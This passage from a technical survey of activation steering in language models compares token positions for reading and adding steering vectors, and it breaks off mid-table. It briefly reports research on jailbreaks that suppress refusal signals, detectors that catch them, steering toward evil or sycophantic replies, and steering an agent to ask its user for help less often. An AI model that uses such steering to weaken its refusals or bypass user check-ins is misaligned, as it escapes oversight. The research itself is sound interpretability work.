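3. In the restoration run, they kept the noise but put back one clean activation, and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, almost half the loss. Activations at the prompt's last token in the final layers were also important, as expected, because the model produces its answer there. At the subject's last token, most of the effect came through the MLPs, whose contribution peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that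 MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject once the model has processed its whole name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

The experiment added noise only to the subject, so it could not show where the model represents the other half of the question, the fact that it asks for a location. It also used probability as its measure, which may make the map's peaks look narrower than they are.

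Similar patterns have appeared in other models. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found one in GPT-J, along with a strong effect of attention at the subject's last token in the earliest layers, probably because attention there joins the pieces of a name. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeated the tracing on four models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, and again found an early site at the last subject token and a late one at the position of the answer. In GPT-2 XL, the last token of a name is the first position with access to the whole name, which would be enough to explain the early site. That explanation does not cover masked diffusion models, which generally attend in both directions. The evidence is much less favourable on whether such a map predicts where editing works.

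### Sentiment gathers at punctuation

Information can also collect at tokens that have no relevant meaning of their own. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave Pythia-2.8B short stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them. Both receive an invitation to a gala, and the story ends with a phrase like "John feels very". To choose correctly between "excited" and "nervous", the model must use the earlier description of John's attitude to parties.

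Tigges and colleagues patched in the values from a story with the opposite preferences and measured how much the difference between the two answers' logits changed. They held the attention weights fixed because patching a comma could otherwise have reduced the model's attention to it.

| Values patched | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The phrase ("John hates parties") and its comma | −75% |
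| The phrase without its comma | −38% |
| The comma alone | −37% |

Patching the commas had as much effect as patching all the words before them. The relative effect of punctuation also grew with distance. In a version of the stories with full stops, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases, and this ratio rose to 1.15 when 22 tokens of irrelevant text followed each phrase.

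The same thing happened in real film reviews. Tigges and colleagues selected reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction from every token at every layer lowered accuracy to 62%, and removing it from the commas alone lowered it to 82%. Replacing the whole activation at each comma with an average comma activation lowered accuracy by almost the same amount, to 81%, so most of what the commas contributed to this task was sentiment.

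The experiments cover one property in models that are small and old by current standards, but they show that editing the obvious token can fail. A probe at "hates" would easily detect the sentiment, but an edit there at a later layer would miss the copy of it at the comma.

### Harmfulness and refusal sit at different tokens

Sentiment is a single property stored at several tokens, whereas harmfulness and refusal look like a single property in chat models but can be read at different tokens. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, started from the observation that a chat model refuses far fewer harmful requests without the template tokens that follow the user's instruction. Something about refusal seemed to form at those tokens, so they compared the last token of the instruction with the last token of the whole prompt. Both can attend to everything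 the user wrote.

Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so an ordinary probe could not have separated harmfulness from refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the exceptions, which were harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. At each position, they checked whether the activations for these exceptions lay closer to the cluster for refused harmful requests or the cluster for accepted harmless ones.

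| Request | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless, but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last instruction token grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the template grouped by how the model went on to respond. None of the positions they examined next to the last instruction token showed the harmfulness pattern.

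Steering gave causal evidence for the distinction. The directions computed at the two positions are nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, yet adding either one makes models refuse harmless requests. To separate their effects, Zhao and colleagues appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", even though "No" meant the request was safe.

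A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer, and that the result might undermine the claim that this direction controls refusal at all. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction is named for its effect, which is to bring out words with a refusing sense, and that these words vary with context. On that account, the end of the template holds something shallower than a decision not to help.

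Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact, so a detector that reads the harmfulness signal can still catch them. One such detector, applied to Qwen2, caught 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained to filter unsafe content. *HARC* (2026) fine-tunes models so that the two signals rise and fall together, at token positions in both the prompt and the reply.

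The result also matters for building steering vectors, because the token position affects what the vector represents. Arditi and colleagues computed their refusal vector by subtracting activations at the template tokens. Much the same subtraction at the last token of the instruction gives a vector for harmfulness.

### Neighbouring source tokens can give very different vectors

Davarmanesh and colleagues tested how much the source position matters for 512 concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. Every prompt ended in the same four template tokens: a marker that opens the header for the next speaker, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a newline. They computed vectors from each of these tokens separately and always added the result at every token position. The table gives the share of concepts they steered successfully.

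| Source token | Fears | Love of a place | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| "assistant" | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Closing marker | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Newline | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

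Earlier work on the same benchmark read from the closing marker, and about nine in ten fears seemed impossible to steer. Reading two tokens earlier made three-quarters of them steerable. No single token was best for every type, so choosing the token by attention, separately at each layer, did better on average. Part of this approach's lead over the earlier method came from that method's poor choice of token, since always reading from the opening marker would have raised the earlier average from 49.3% to 61.3%.

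Davarmanesh and colleagues then also used attention to label the prompts, because a prefix affects some prompts more than others. For example, a fear of snakes affects the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" more than the answer to a question about the colour of the sky. They replaced the usual labels of 1 (with the prefix) and 0 (without it) with the amount of attention the source token gave to the prefix, so that prompts where the prefix had little influence counted for less. Success rose above 90%. Reading from the token whose activation changed most when they added the prefix worked less well than using attention.

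### Reading before the behaviour or after it

All four of those template tokens come before the reply. Many steering vectors are instead taken from replies that show the behaviour, on the reasonable assumption that a model will represent emoji, for example, in text full of emoji. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their 20 target behaviours included mentioning coffee, sounding angry, refusing, and talking nonsense. They varied the text and token positions that the vector came from, but always added it only during the reply.

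| Source text | Last token | Mean of all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with an instruction, no answer | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Prompt and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The source that worked best on average was an instruction to produce the behaviour, with no examples of it. Ye and colleagues argue that good vectors come from the "execution boundary", the point where the model is about to produce the behaviour. Consistent with this, vectors from prompts that combined an instruction, some worked examples and an unfinished sentence worked even better. One such prompt for "dog" ended with "I feel less stressed with my".

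Their account also has to explain why averaging over the prompt and answer works fairly well. In an emoji-heavy answer, each token follows some emoji but also precedes more, so the average includes many states in which the model is about to continue the style. When Ye and colleagues removed the component of these averaged vectors along a direction computed at the execution boundary, success fell from 52.1% to 30.5% in Gemma and from 52.7% to 33.4% in Qwen. They also tested 16 tasks with one-word answers, such as giving the opposite of "big", where the model has nothing left to continue after the answer. Vectors read just before the answer steered far better than averages over text that contained it.

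That last comparison changes both the text and the positions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of position. A narrower test kept the prompts the same. For the prompts with an instruction, examples and an unfinished sentence, reading the last token instead of averaging over all tokens raised success on the 20 behaviours by 7 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model.

The averages also hide exceptions. With difference-in-means vectors in Gemma, averaging over prompt and answer beat the last token of the prompt, 78.6% to 76.7%. For mentioning an object, the best source was the last token of the combined prompt and answer, at 84.7%, but that source worked for refusal only 3.7% of the time. Contrastive activation addition also works, though it takes its vectors from the answer letter, when the model's choice is already in the text. The scores in the table are the best that Ye and colleagues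 found over a range of layers and strengths, which inflates the results for every source. When they chose those settings on separate questions, the last token of the prompt still beat the average over answers by 20 to 29 points.

Even when read at the right token, a prompt's last activation reflects the chat format, the question and the unfinished sentence as well as the behaviour. To remove this other information, Ye and colleagues subtracted the activation for a prompt with the same ending but without the instruction and examples. This raised the success rate of averaged vectors from 60.1% to 86.3% in Gemma and from 34.8% to 54.6% in Llama, compared with subtracting activations for ordinary examples that lacked the behaviour.

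Some properties, such as the language of a text, are present throughout it rather than starting at a particular token. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that averaging activations over all tokens gives better language vectors than using the last token alone. Every word carries evidence of the language, but the last token is often a punctuation mark that many languages share.

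### Concepts spread over a long reply

Verse poses a similar difficulty on the output side, since no single token of a poem makes it a poem. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, responded by locating attention heads instead of tokens, because heads move information between positions throughout a reply. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one token, such as "Respond in prose" and "Respond in verse", and collected the model's full reply to each. Then they ran the prose prompt with one head's output patched in from the verse prompt, and computed

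effect of the head = log P(verse reply) − log P(prose reply)

where both probabilities are for the whole reply, given the prose prompt and the patched head. A head that makes the poem more likely relative to the prose scores highly, even if it changes no particular word by much. They ranked all heads this way and steered the top few per cent.

The experiments covered refusal, sycophancy and verse in three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters. A response counted as a success only if an automatic judge gave it top marks for the concept, relevance and fluency. With suitable settings, steering at most 5% of heads succeeded at least 80% of the time in every case except refusal in SOLAR-10.7B. Averaged over all steering strengths and numbers of heads, the success rate was 40% for heads chosen by patching, 34% for heads chosen by probes and 27% for heads chosen at random. A faster approximation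 of patching, which estimates the effect of every head from two forward passes and one backward pass, also averaged 40%.

Heads chosen by probes sometimes did better than those chosen by patching. In Qwen, they did so by 45% to 20% when Sankaranarayanan and colleagues replaced head outputs with their average on verse prompts. For sycophancy, the choice of heads mattered little, since steering a random 3% of them could succeed every time on the prompts used to build the vectors. On new sycophancy prompts, the best methods succeeded only 10–30% of the time. For some models and tasks, steering all the heads worked as well as steering the selected ones.

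### Choosing which tokens to read from

These findings suggest trying the last token of the name first for a fact about a person or place, and the end of the user's instruction for a judgement about a request. They suggest the template tokens, or the position just before the behaviour would begin, for an imminent behaviour, and an average over many tokens for a property like language. A string that the model must reproduce over several tokens, such as an email address, does not fit neatly into any of these cases.

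The candidates still need to be tested against one another, because results for two adjacent template tokens can be as far apart as 74.5% and 9.3%. The most informative test is to steer by both adding and subtracting each vector on prompts that weren't used to build it. If two properties usually occur together, the examples should include cases where only one is present. For harmfulness and refusal, these could be harmful requests that a model accepts.

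These findings don't settle where to add the vector, because each group varied the vector's source but not the positions where it was added. Davarmanesh and colleagues added theirs at every token, Ye and colleagues added theirs only during the reply, and Sankaranarayanan and colleagues added a separate vector at each token of the user's query.

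## Is it enough to steer the prompt, or a single token?

For some behaviours, editing four prompt tokens, or only the last one, can steer a model about as well as editing every token, and it usually does less harm to the model's other abilities. The exceptions include long prompts in smaller models and prompts that forbid the behaviour. The evidence comes mostly from experiments that keep the model and the behaviour fixed and vary which tokens are edited.

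### Each choice of positions needs its own strength

Such a comparison is fair only if each set of positions is steered at a strength that suits it. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that these strengths differ widely. They computed difference-in-means vectors for 100 concepts and added them at four sets of positions in two small chat models. For each set, they looked for the lowest strength at which most replies began to break down into nonsense or repetition.

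| Positions steered | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All reply tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt and reply tokens | 3 | 3 |

Steering could be 10 to 16 times as strong at the last prompt token as across the whole prompt before it did damage. The figures for reply tokens are harder to interpret because replies stopped after 32 tokens, which left little time for damage that builds up over a long answer to appear.

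### Training a vector for a few prompt tokens

Bao and colleagues train the strength α together with the vector v, so they don't have to choose α by hand. The edit is active only at the chosen positions during training. For each concept, they use 72 instructions unrelated to it, each paired with a GPT-4o mini reply that works the concept in, and training makes those replies more probable. Because the model receives only the product αv, α and v can easily learn at mismatched speeds. An analysis of very wide networks gave them the rule that the learning rate for α should grow as √n and the rate for v should shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of entries in an activation. A researcher tunes these settings once for a given layer of a model, and every vector trained there afterwards comes with its own strength.

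They then trained separate vectors for different positions, covering some number of tokens at the start of the prompt, at its end, or both. GPT-4o mini graded each reply from 0 to 2 on three scales: how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so one low grade reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. For example, grades of 2, 2 and 0.5 have a harmonic mean of 1.0 and an ordinary average of 1.5.

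| Positions steered | Gemma 2 2B, overall | Gemma 2 9B, overall | Qwen2.5 32B, overall | Qwen2.5 32B, concept only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompt and reply tokens | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| All prompt tokens | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 1.58 |
| First 4 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Last 4 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| First 1 and last 1 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 1.24 |
| First 2 and last 2 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.16 | 1.33 |
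| First 4 and last 4 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 1.30 |

Steering the whole prompt made the replies express the concept most strongly in all three models, even compared with steering both the prompt and the reply, but it made the replies worse in other ways. Steering two tokens at each end of the prompt gave the best overall scores. Steering eight tokens instead of four did not improve the scores, and neither did putting all four at the start.

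Each score is the best from a search over training settings. Bao and colleagues picked the best overall and concept scores separately, so the two Qwen columns may describe different vectors. They tested only ten concepts per model, and on Gemma 2 2B most of the differences are a few hundredths of a point. The prompts were also short, averaging 21 tokens for Gemma 2 2B and 13 for Qwen, so four tokens made up about a fifth to a third of the prompt.

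In the Gemma models, the four tokens come from the template, not the user's instruction: the marker that begins every text, the marker that opens the user's turn, the word "model" and the newline before the reply. Before the edit, they contain no information about, for example, the Golden Gate Bridge. The result therefore supports the locality assumption's second claim, that editing a few identifiable tokens is sufficient, but not its first, that those tokens already held the relevant information.

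### What full-sequence steering costs

Bao and colleagues repeated the comparison on AxBench, with 500 concepts for each Gemma model and 100 for Qwen. The scores here are for vectors trained on pairs of replies, one with the concept and one without. These vectors worked better than vectors trained only on replies with the concept.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
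| Written instruction to include the concept | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Vector at all prompt and reply tokens | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Vector at 4 prompt tokens | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

The four-token vectors scored higher than the full-sequence ones each time, though by only 0.02 to 0.03 on the Gemma models. On Gemma 2 9B, asking for the concept in the prompt still worked much better than either. An untrained difference-in-means vector, added at every token, scored about 0.3 on both Gemma models, so training mattered far more than position.

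Position made a larger difference to the models' other abilities. Bao and colleagues steered models with the vectors for 50 concepts and tested them on tinyGSM8K, a condensed set of arithmetic word problems, and tinyMMLU, a condensed set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. In a separate test, they had GPT-4o mini rewrite ordinary instructions to forbid the concept, for example by asking for places to visit in November without any reference to night-time. The results below are for Qwen2.5 32B, with vectors trained only on replies that contain the concept.

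| Method | tinyGSM8K | tinyMMLU | Steering score when the prompt forbids the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.0% | 74.0% | – |
| Written instruction | 93.4% | 63.8% | 0.125 |
| All tokens, full strength | 6.6% | 41.1% | 0.914 |
| All tokens, 80% strength | 32.7% | 51.5% | 0.665 |
| All tokens, 50% strength | 82.0% | 62.7% | 0.149 |
| 4 prompt tokens | 78.2% | 58.4% | 0.707 |

Steering only four tokens avoids most of the fall from 97.0% to 6.6% seen with full-sequence steering. Halving the strength of the full-sequence vector avoids slightly more, so the fall comes from combining many positions with a high strength. But halving the strength also reduces the vector's effect on the model when the prompt pushes in the opposite direction, from 0.914 to 0.149.

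It is fairer to compare methods that resist such prompts about equally. With the full-sequence vector at 80% strength, the model scored 0.665 under suppression and solved a third of the arithmetic problems. With the four-token vector, it scored 0.707 and solved more than three-quarters. Full-sequence steering at full strength still resists these prompts most, which matters when the person who steers the model and the person who writes the prompt want different things. On Gemma 2 9B, for example, it scored 0.791 under suppression, compared with 0.582 for the four-token vector.

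Some of the lost accuracy comes from how answers were marked. A model steered toward a concept about programming constructs answered a question about a delivery order with a short program that would have computed the right total. Bao and colleagues marked this wrong because the answer didn't include the number. A written instruction to include the concept also lowered accuracy, from 79.0% to 61.0% on Gemma 2 2B, so including the concept can interfere with the arithmetic even without steering.

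Changes in attention are one possible explanation for the rest of the damage. Bao and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B's attention maps for the request "How can I make a cake?" in the layer just after the edit. With the full-sequence vector, three of the eight heads almost stopped attending to the words of the request and attended mostly to the first token of the text. With the four-token vector, the maps stayed close to those of the unsteered model. This comparison covers only one prompt and one concept, but it fits with Cheng and colleagues' finding that refusal steering keeps about nine-tenths of its effect when the attention weights cannot change. Shifts in attention may do harm without contributing much to the steered behaviour.

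### Long prompts weaken the edit in smaller models

The arithmetic test also covers long prompts, since each question follows five worked examples that bring the prompt to about 1,000 tokens. Bao and colleagues graded each reply for both the concept and the answer.

| Score on prompts of about 1,000 tokens | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept, all tokens steered | 1.184 | 0.956 | 1.024 |
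| Concept, 4 prompt tokens steered | 0.330 | 0.506 | 1.016 |
| Overall, all tokens steered | 0.657 | 0.640 | 0.749 |
| Overall, 4 prompt tokens steered | 0.362 | 0.489 | 1.036 |

On the Gemma models, the concept was often missing from the replies after a four-token edit. One likely reason is that the model's attention is also spread over a thousand unedited tokens, which dilutes the effect of the four edited ones. Full-sequence steering edits those other tokens too, along with each new token of the reply. The vectors were also trained on short prompts, and vectors trained on long ones might work better.

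Steering only a few tokens can still work with a long prompt, as it did in Qwen2.5 32B. The model's concept score was the same either way, and its replies followed the instructions much better with four-token steering. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's greater capability. But their experiment covers only three models from two families, so it cannot separate the effect of size from other differences between Gemma and Qwen.

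### Can an ordinary vector work at a few tokens?

Bao and colleagues warn that a vector made for the full sequence can't just be reused on a few prompt tokens. For the same concept, vectors trained for the full sequence and vectors trained for a few prompt tokens point in quite different directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.25. Two vectors trained for the same positions with different objectives are much closer, above 0.5. Moving a vector would also require searching for a new strength, because a strength that suits hundreds of tokens is usually too weak for four, as expected from the rule for trading positions against strength.

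Different directions can sometimes produce the same behaviour, so a low cosine similarity does not prove that a full-sequence vector would fail at four tokens. Zhu and Zhu steer successfully at a single token with ordinary difference-in-means vectors, but they search again for the right strength. They also take their vectors from the last prompt token, where the edit begins. They mostly steer broad qualities such as safety and politeness, which are easier targets for difference-in-means vectors than AxBench's narrow concepts.

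Their method, Prefix Steering, starts at the last prompt token and stops after a set number of tokens. A one-token span is prompt-only steering, and a five-token span also covers the first four tokens of the reply. They compare both with what they call full steering, which starts at the same token and never stops. Unlike the full-sequence vectors of Bao and colleagues, full steering skips the earlier prompt tokens.

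The experiments used Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and OLMo 3 7B and 32B, with five tasks:

- refusing harmful requests, or answering them harmlessly
- writing with positive sentiment
- writing politely
- ending a maths solution with the answer in a box
- ending a maths solution with the answer in plain text

For the first three, Zhu and Zhu averaged activations over 100 positive and 100 negative texts and measured the models' remaining abilities on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. For the last two, they took the activation for a maths problem with the format instruction, subtracted the activation for the same problem without it, and measured accuracy on the maths problems. They tried nine layers and several strengths on 50 tuning examples, then chose the combination that produced the behaviour most often while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered accuracy.

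Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of full steering and preserved more accuracy. In a closer look at refusal in OLMo 3 7B, steering a longer span added a little safety but reduced accuracy further. Raising the strength partly made up for a short span, but with full steering it added little safety and substantially reduced accuracy. Full steering controlled the behaviour better in some of the other settings. A written instruction worked well for sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering worked better for safety and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models tend to box their answers by default, so a request for plain text has to override that tendency.

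The coarse choice of strengths may have put full steering at a disadvantage. The four options were 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average length of an activation, so if the best strength for full steering was about 0.3, the search would have missed it. Steering a single token tolerates a wider range of strengths, judging by the breaking points that Gao and colleagues found. Zhu and Zhu got broadly similar results with a second method, which rotates each activation to a chosen angle from the vector and keeps its length. That method used five evenly spaced angles, so the result is probably not due to the coarse strengths alone.

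The maths tasks give the best evidence that a brief edit can have a late effect. Solutions could run to 4,096 tokens, and the automatic judge accepted a reply only if its final line had exactly the required form. An edit of one or five tokens at the start still influenced that line, after all the reasoning. It is unknown whether the cache or the text carried the effect. Both tasks also require the behaviour only once, at a predictable moment. Zhu and Zhu say that longer replies, and tasks that need control at several stages, might require continued steering.

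### A single cache entry

Belitsky and colleagues edited only the stored keys and values of one prompt token, not any activations. They tested whether this would make six small models reason step by step on four benchmarks. The edit improved accuracy over the unsteered model in 20 of the 24 model-benchmark combinations, often by only one or two points. It led to higher accuracy than the instruction "Let's think step by step" in 13.

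The edit changed the form of the replies more reliably than their correctness. All six models wrote longer answers with the edited cache than with the instruction. But when Belitsky and colleagues sampled five answers to each arithmetic question instead of always taking the most probable token, average accuracy fell slightly in five of the six models. Llama 3.1 70B gained more on harder problems. The edit raised its accuracy on a set of competition maths questions from 66.2% to 73.6%, while the instruction lowered it to 62.7%. On graduate-level science questions, the edit and the instruction both raised its accuracy from 40.4% to 45.0%.

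A single entry could also impose a particular style of reasoning. Belitsky and colleagues wrote out solutions to 20 questions in five styles, made one pair of key and value vectors for each style, and tested them on a model with 360 million parameters. The model followed the intended style in 95% of replies for numbered steps and for chains of causes, and in 90% for analogy, but in only 35% for a stated strategy followed by its execution and 15% for a format with labels in square brackets. They suspect the bracketed format was rare in the model's training data.

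All the replies that reasoned by analogy began with "Just like". An edit that only makes those words likely might also produce the rest of the style, because the model would then complete the comparison.

### When the first word does most of the work

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) measured how much the first word can affect a model's answer. They used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors, rewarding correct answers to maths problems and leaving the model's weights unchanged. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the original model and a fully trained one. An edit after the last layer can only change the probabilities of the next token, so the improvement had to come from the choice of words.

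The vector was closer to the direction for "To" than to that for any other individual word. Across 1,000 problems, its largest effect was to make "To" more probable as the first word of the reply. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised the original model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the gain from the vector itself.

The effect was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, where the last-layer vector helped less overall and the favoured word was "Step". When the model always chose the most probable token, supplying "Step" worked better than steering, probably because the vector is still applied at every later token, where it is no longer useful. Vectors trained on a second set of problems favoured the same two words.

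The vector acted throughout the reply, but most of its benefit in Qwen came from the last prompt token, where the model generates its first word. This finding applies to the last layer in particular. A vector one layer earlier improved accuracy more. It favoured "To" as well, but also changed words in the middle of solutions, for example from "solution" to "calculations", which perhaps kept the model from finishing too soon.

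Other single-token results could have the same explanation. In one example from Zhu and Zhu, the steered model writes "Sorry" and goes on to refuse. Starting the unsteered model's response with "Sorry" would show how much of the refusal follows from that word alone. The first word is less likely to explain the maths results, because it is hard to predict from the opening of a solution whether the last line will have a box in it.

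### What happens if only the reply is steered?

If a model's behavior is set while it processes the prompt, steering that begins with the reply might come too late. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) reports a case of this in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, working as an agent. In each of 50 scenarios, the model had up to five turns and could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user for help. Without steering, it mostly asked for help. Yap trained a probe for autonomy on the features of a sparse autoencoder, turned the probe's weights into a steering vector, and added the vector at one layer in the middle of the model.

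The table gives the results at a strength of 2. Cohen's d is the difference between the steered and unsteered averages, divided by the standard deviation.

| Tokens steered | Requests for help per scenario | Other tool calls per scenario | Cohen's d for other tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.04 | 0.30 | – |
| Prompt and reply | 0.12 | 2.10 | 1.01 |
| Prompt only | 0.24 | 1.16 | 0.61 |
| Reply only | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

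Steering the prompt alone produced a large part of the full effect, and steering the reply alone produced no detectable effect. With 50 scenarios per condition, the margin of error on d is roughly ±0.4, so reply-only steering (last row) could still have a modest effect, but probably not one as large as prompt-only steering. The prompt-only result is also somewhat uncertain. After correction for the study's 35 steered conditions, the fall in requests for help was statistically significant (p = 0.0007), but the rise in other tool calls just missed the threshold (p = 0.002).

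The reply-only edit may also have been too weak. Yap tried it only at strengths of 1 and 2, and at 1, steering the prompt or every token also had no significant effect on how often the model asked for help. With reply-only steering at 2, the model used no tools in 38% of scenarios, the same as without steering, so there was no sign that the edit was close to damaging the output. In the two models that Gao and colleagues tested, reply tokens tolerated at least ten times the strength that prompt tokens did. Testing reply-only steering at 5 or 10 would have been much more informative.

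Yap concludes that the model commits to asking or acting while it processes the prompt, and that its recurrent layers carry the decision into the reply. This is plausible because 30 of the 40 layers are recurrent. But the other ten are attention layers, which also store the edited prompt, so the experiment cannot show which kind of layer was responsible. It also does not include a model without recurrent layers for comparison.

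Autonomy was also the only trait that Yap tested with reply-only steering. For deference, steering only the prompt worked about as well as steering everything (d = 0.80 against 0.76). All five vectors in the study, whatever trait they came from, mainly shifted the same tendency to act instead of asking, so the results may not extend to tone, format or subject matter.

Steering the reply often works in ordinary transformers, as it did for Panickssery and colleagues and Ye and colleagues. Many behaviours, such as mentioning coffee or sounding angry, can begin at almost any point in a reply. But the choice between asking for help and searching the web may depend much more on how the model has processed the request.

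## Do all tokens of the reply need the same steering?

Most methods that steer a reply add the same vector at the same strength to every token. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), however, in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how far a written instruction moves the activation at each token of a reply, and found large changes at some tokens and almost none at others.

### What an instruction does to each token

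Heyman and Vandeputte first had a model write a reply under an instruction, such as one to be sycophantic. They then ran that reply through the model twice, once after the prompt with the instruction and once after the same prompt without it. Because the words of the reply are identical in both runs, the instruction must account for any difference between the activations:

Δᵢ = hᵢ (with the instruction) − hᵢ (without it)

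Adding Δᵢ at every reply token would therefore reproduce the instruction's full effect up to that layer. Constant steering instead adds the same vector, αv, at every token.

The size of Δᵢ varied widely between tokens in every model they examined. In their printed examples of sycophancy, from Llama 3.2 3B, it was consistently larger at sentence markers and at what they call branching points, where the reply could turn towards flattery or away from it. They found this pattern by looking at examples, so it is less certain than the variation.

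To imitate it, they let each token's own activation set the strength:

hᵢ ← hᵢ + α λ(hᵢ) v

λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

Training sets the vector v, the weights w and the number b. If w · h + b is 2 at one token and −1 at another, the first receives 2αv and the second receives nothing. With w = 0, every token receives the same amount, as in constant steering. Heyman and Vandeputte call these prompt steering replacement models. The models are based on the assumption that an instruction shifts every token's activation along one direction, by an amount that can be estimated from the activation itself.

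Heyman and Vandeputte tested steering on three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. They trained all four steering methods in the table to reproduce the activations that an instruction caused. Stronger steering usually makes text less coherent, so they compared the methods at the strength where replies were as coherent as those written under the instruction. The scores show how strongly the replies expressed the trait, out of 100.

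| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Token-specific strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-specific strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Written instruction | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the strength across tokens helped a lot when steering at one layer but very little when steering at all layers, probably because later layers partly correct for constant steering. Right after constant steering at one layer, the activations resembled those produced by an instruction less than unsteered activations did, but a few layers later they resembled them more. The tokens end up with different amounts of steering, but the researcher does not always have to set those amounts.

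Token-specific strength had a larger advantage on format instructions, such as avoiding commas or answering in JSON. When steered at one layer, four models followed the format 55–66% of the time with token-specific strength and 11–19% with constant strength, compared with 7–12% without steering. Both methods used the strengths learned in training, without further tuning. Steering all layers narrowed the gap again, and constant steering did better on Mistral 7B, at 69.2% to 61.1%. A written instruction still worked best on two of the four models. Some formats need a detail that a single direction cannot encode, such as the number of sections to write.

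On Gemma 2 2B, token-specific steering at all layers scored 0.871 on AxBench, compared with 0.783 for constant steering at all layers and 0.731 for a written instruction. On Gemma 2 9B, the scores were 1.120, 1.053 and 1.075, respectively. Token-specific steering scored higher than the instruction because its replies expressed the concept more strongly, but on the 2B model they were noticeably less relevant to the question.

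### One reply, two opposite directions

A reply whose parts need different steering is a harder case for constant steering. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) asked models to return a JSON object with three fields: two edited versions of a document and an exact copy of it. Steering had to make the first version negative and the second positive, and leave the copy unchanged. With one sentiment vector, this requires a negative strength in the first field, a positive strength in the second and roughly zero in the third.

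Their rule resembles that of Heyman and Vandeputte but has no floor at zero, so it can push a token backwards:

hᵢ ← hᵢ + (c · hᵢ + b) v

The method takes v from a probe and learns c and b for every layer from ten example replies. It achieved high accuracy on both edited fields in all four models, and the copies were nearly perfect. No fixed strength worked for both fields, and many of the larger strengths broke the JSON. The same was true when the two versions had to differ in vocabulary or length.

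Most tasks do not require opposite behaviours in one reply, and the benefit for these tasks varies. Hsu and colleagues tested 11 such tasks with 50 prompts each. The table shows average success over the four models for the three tasks with the largest gains and the three with the smallest.

| Task | Fixed strength | Strength set from context |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding repetition | 58.5% | 93.8% |
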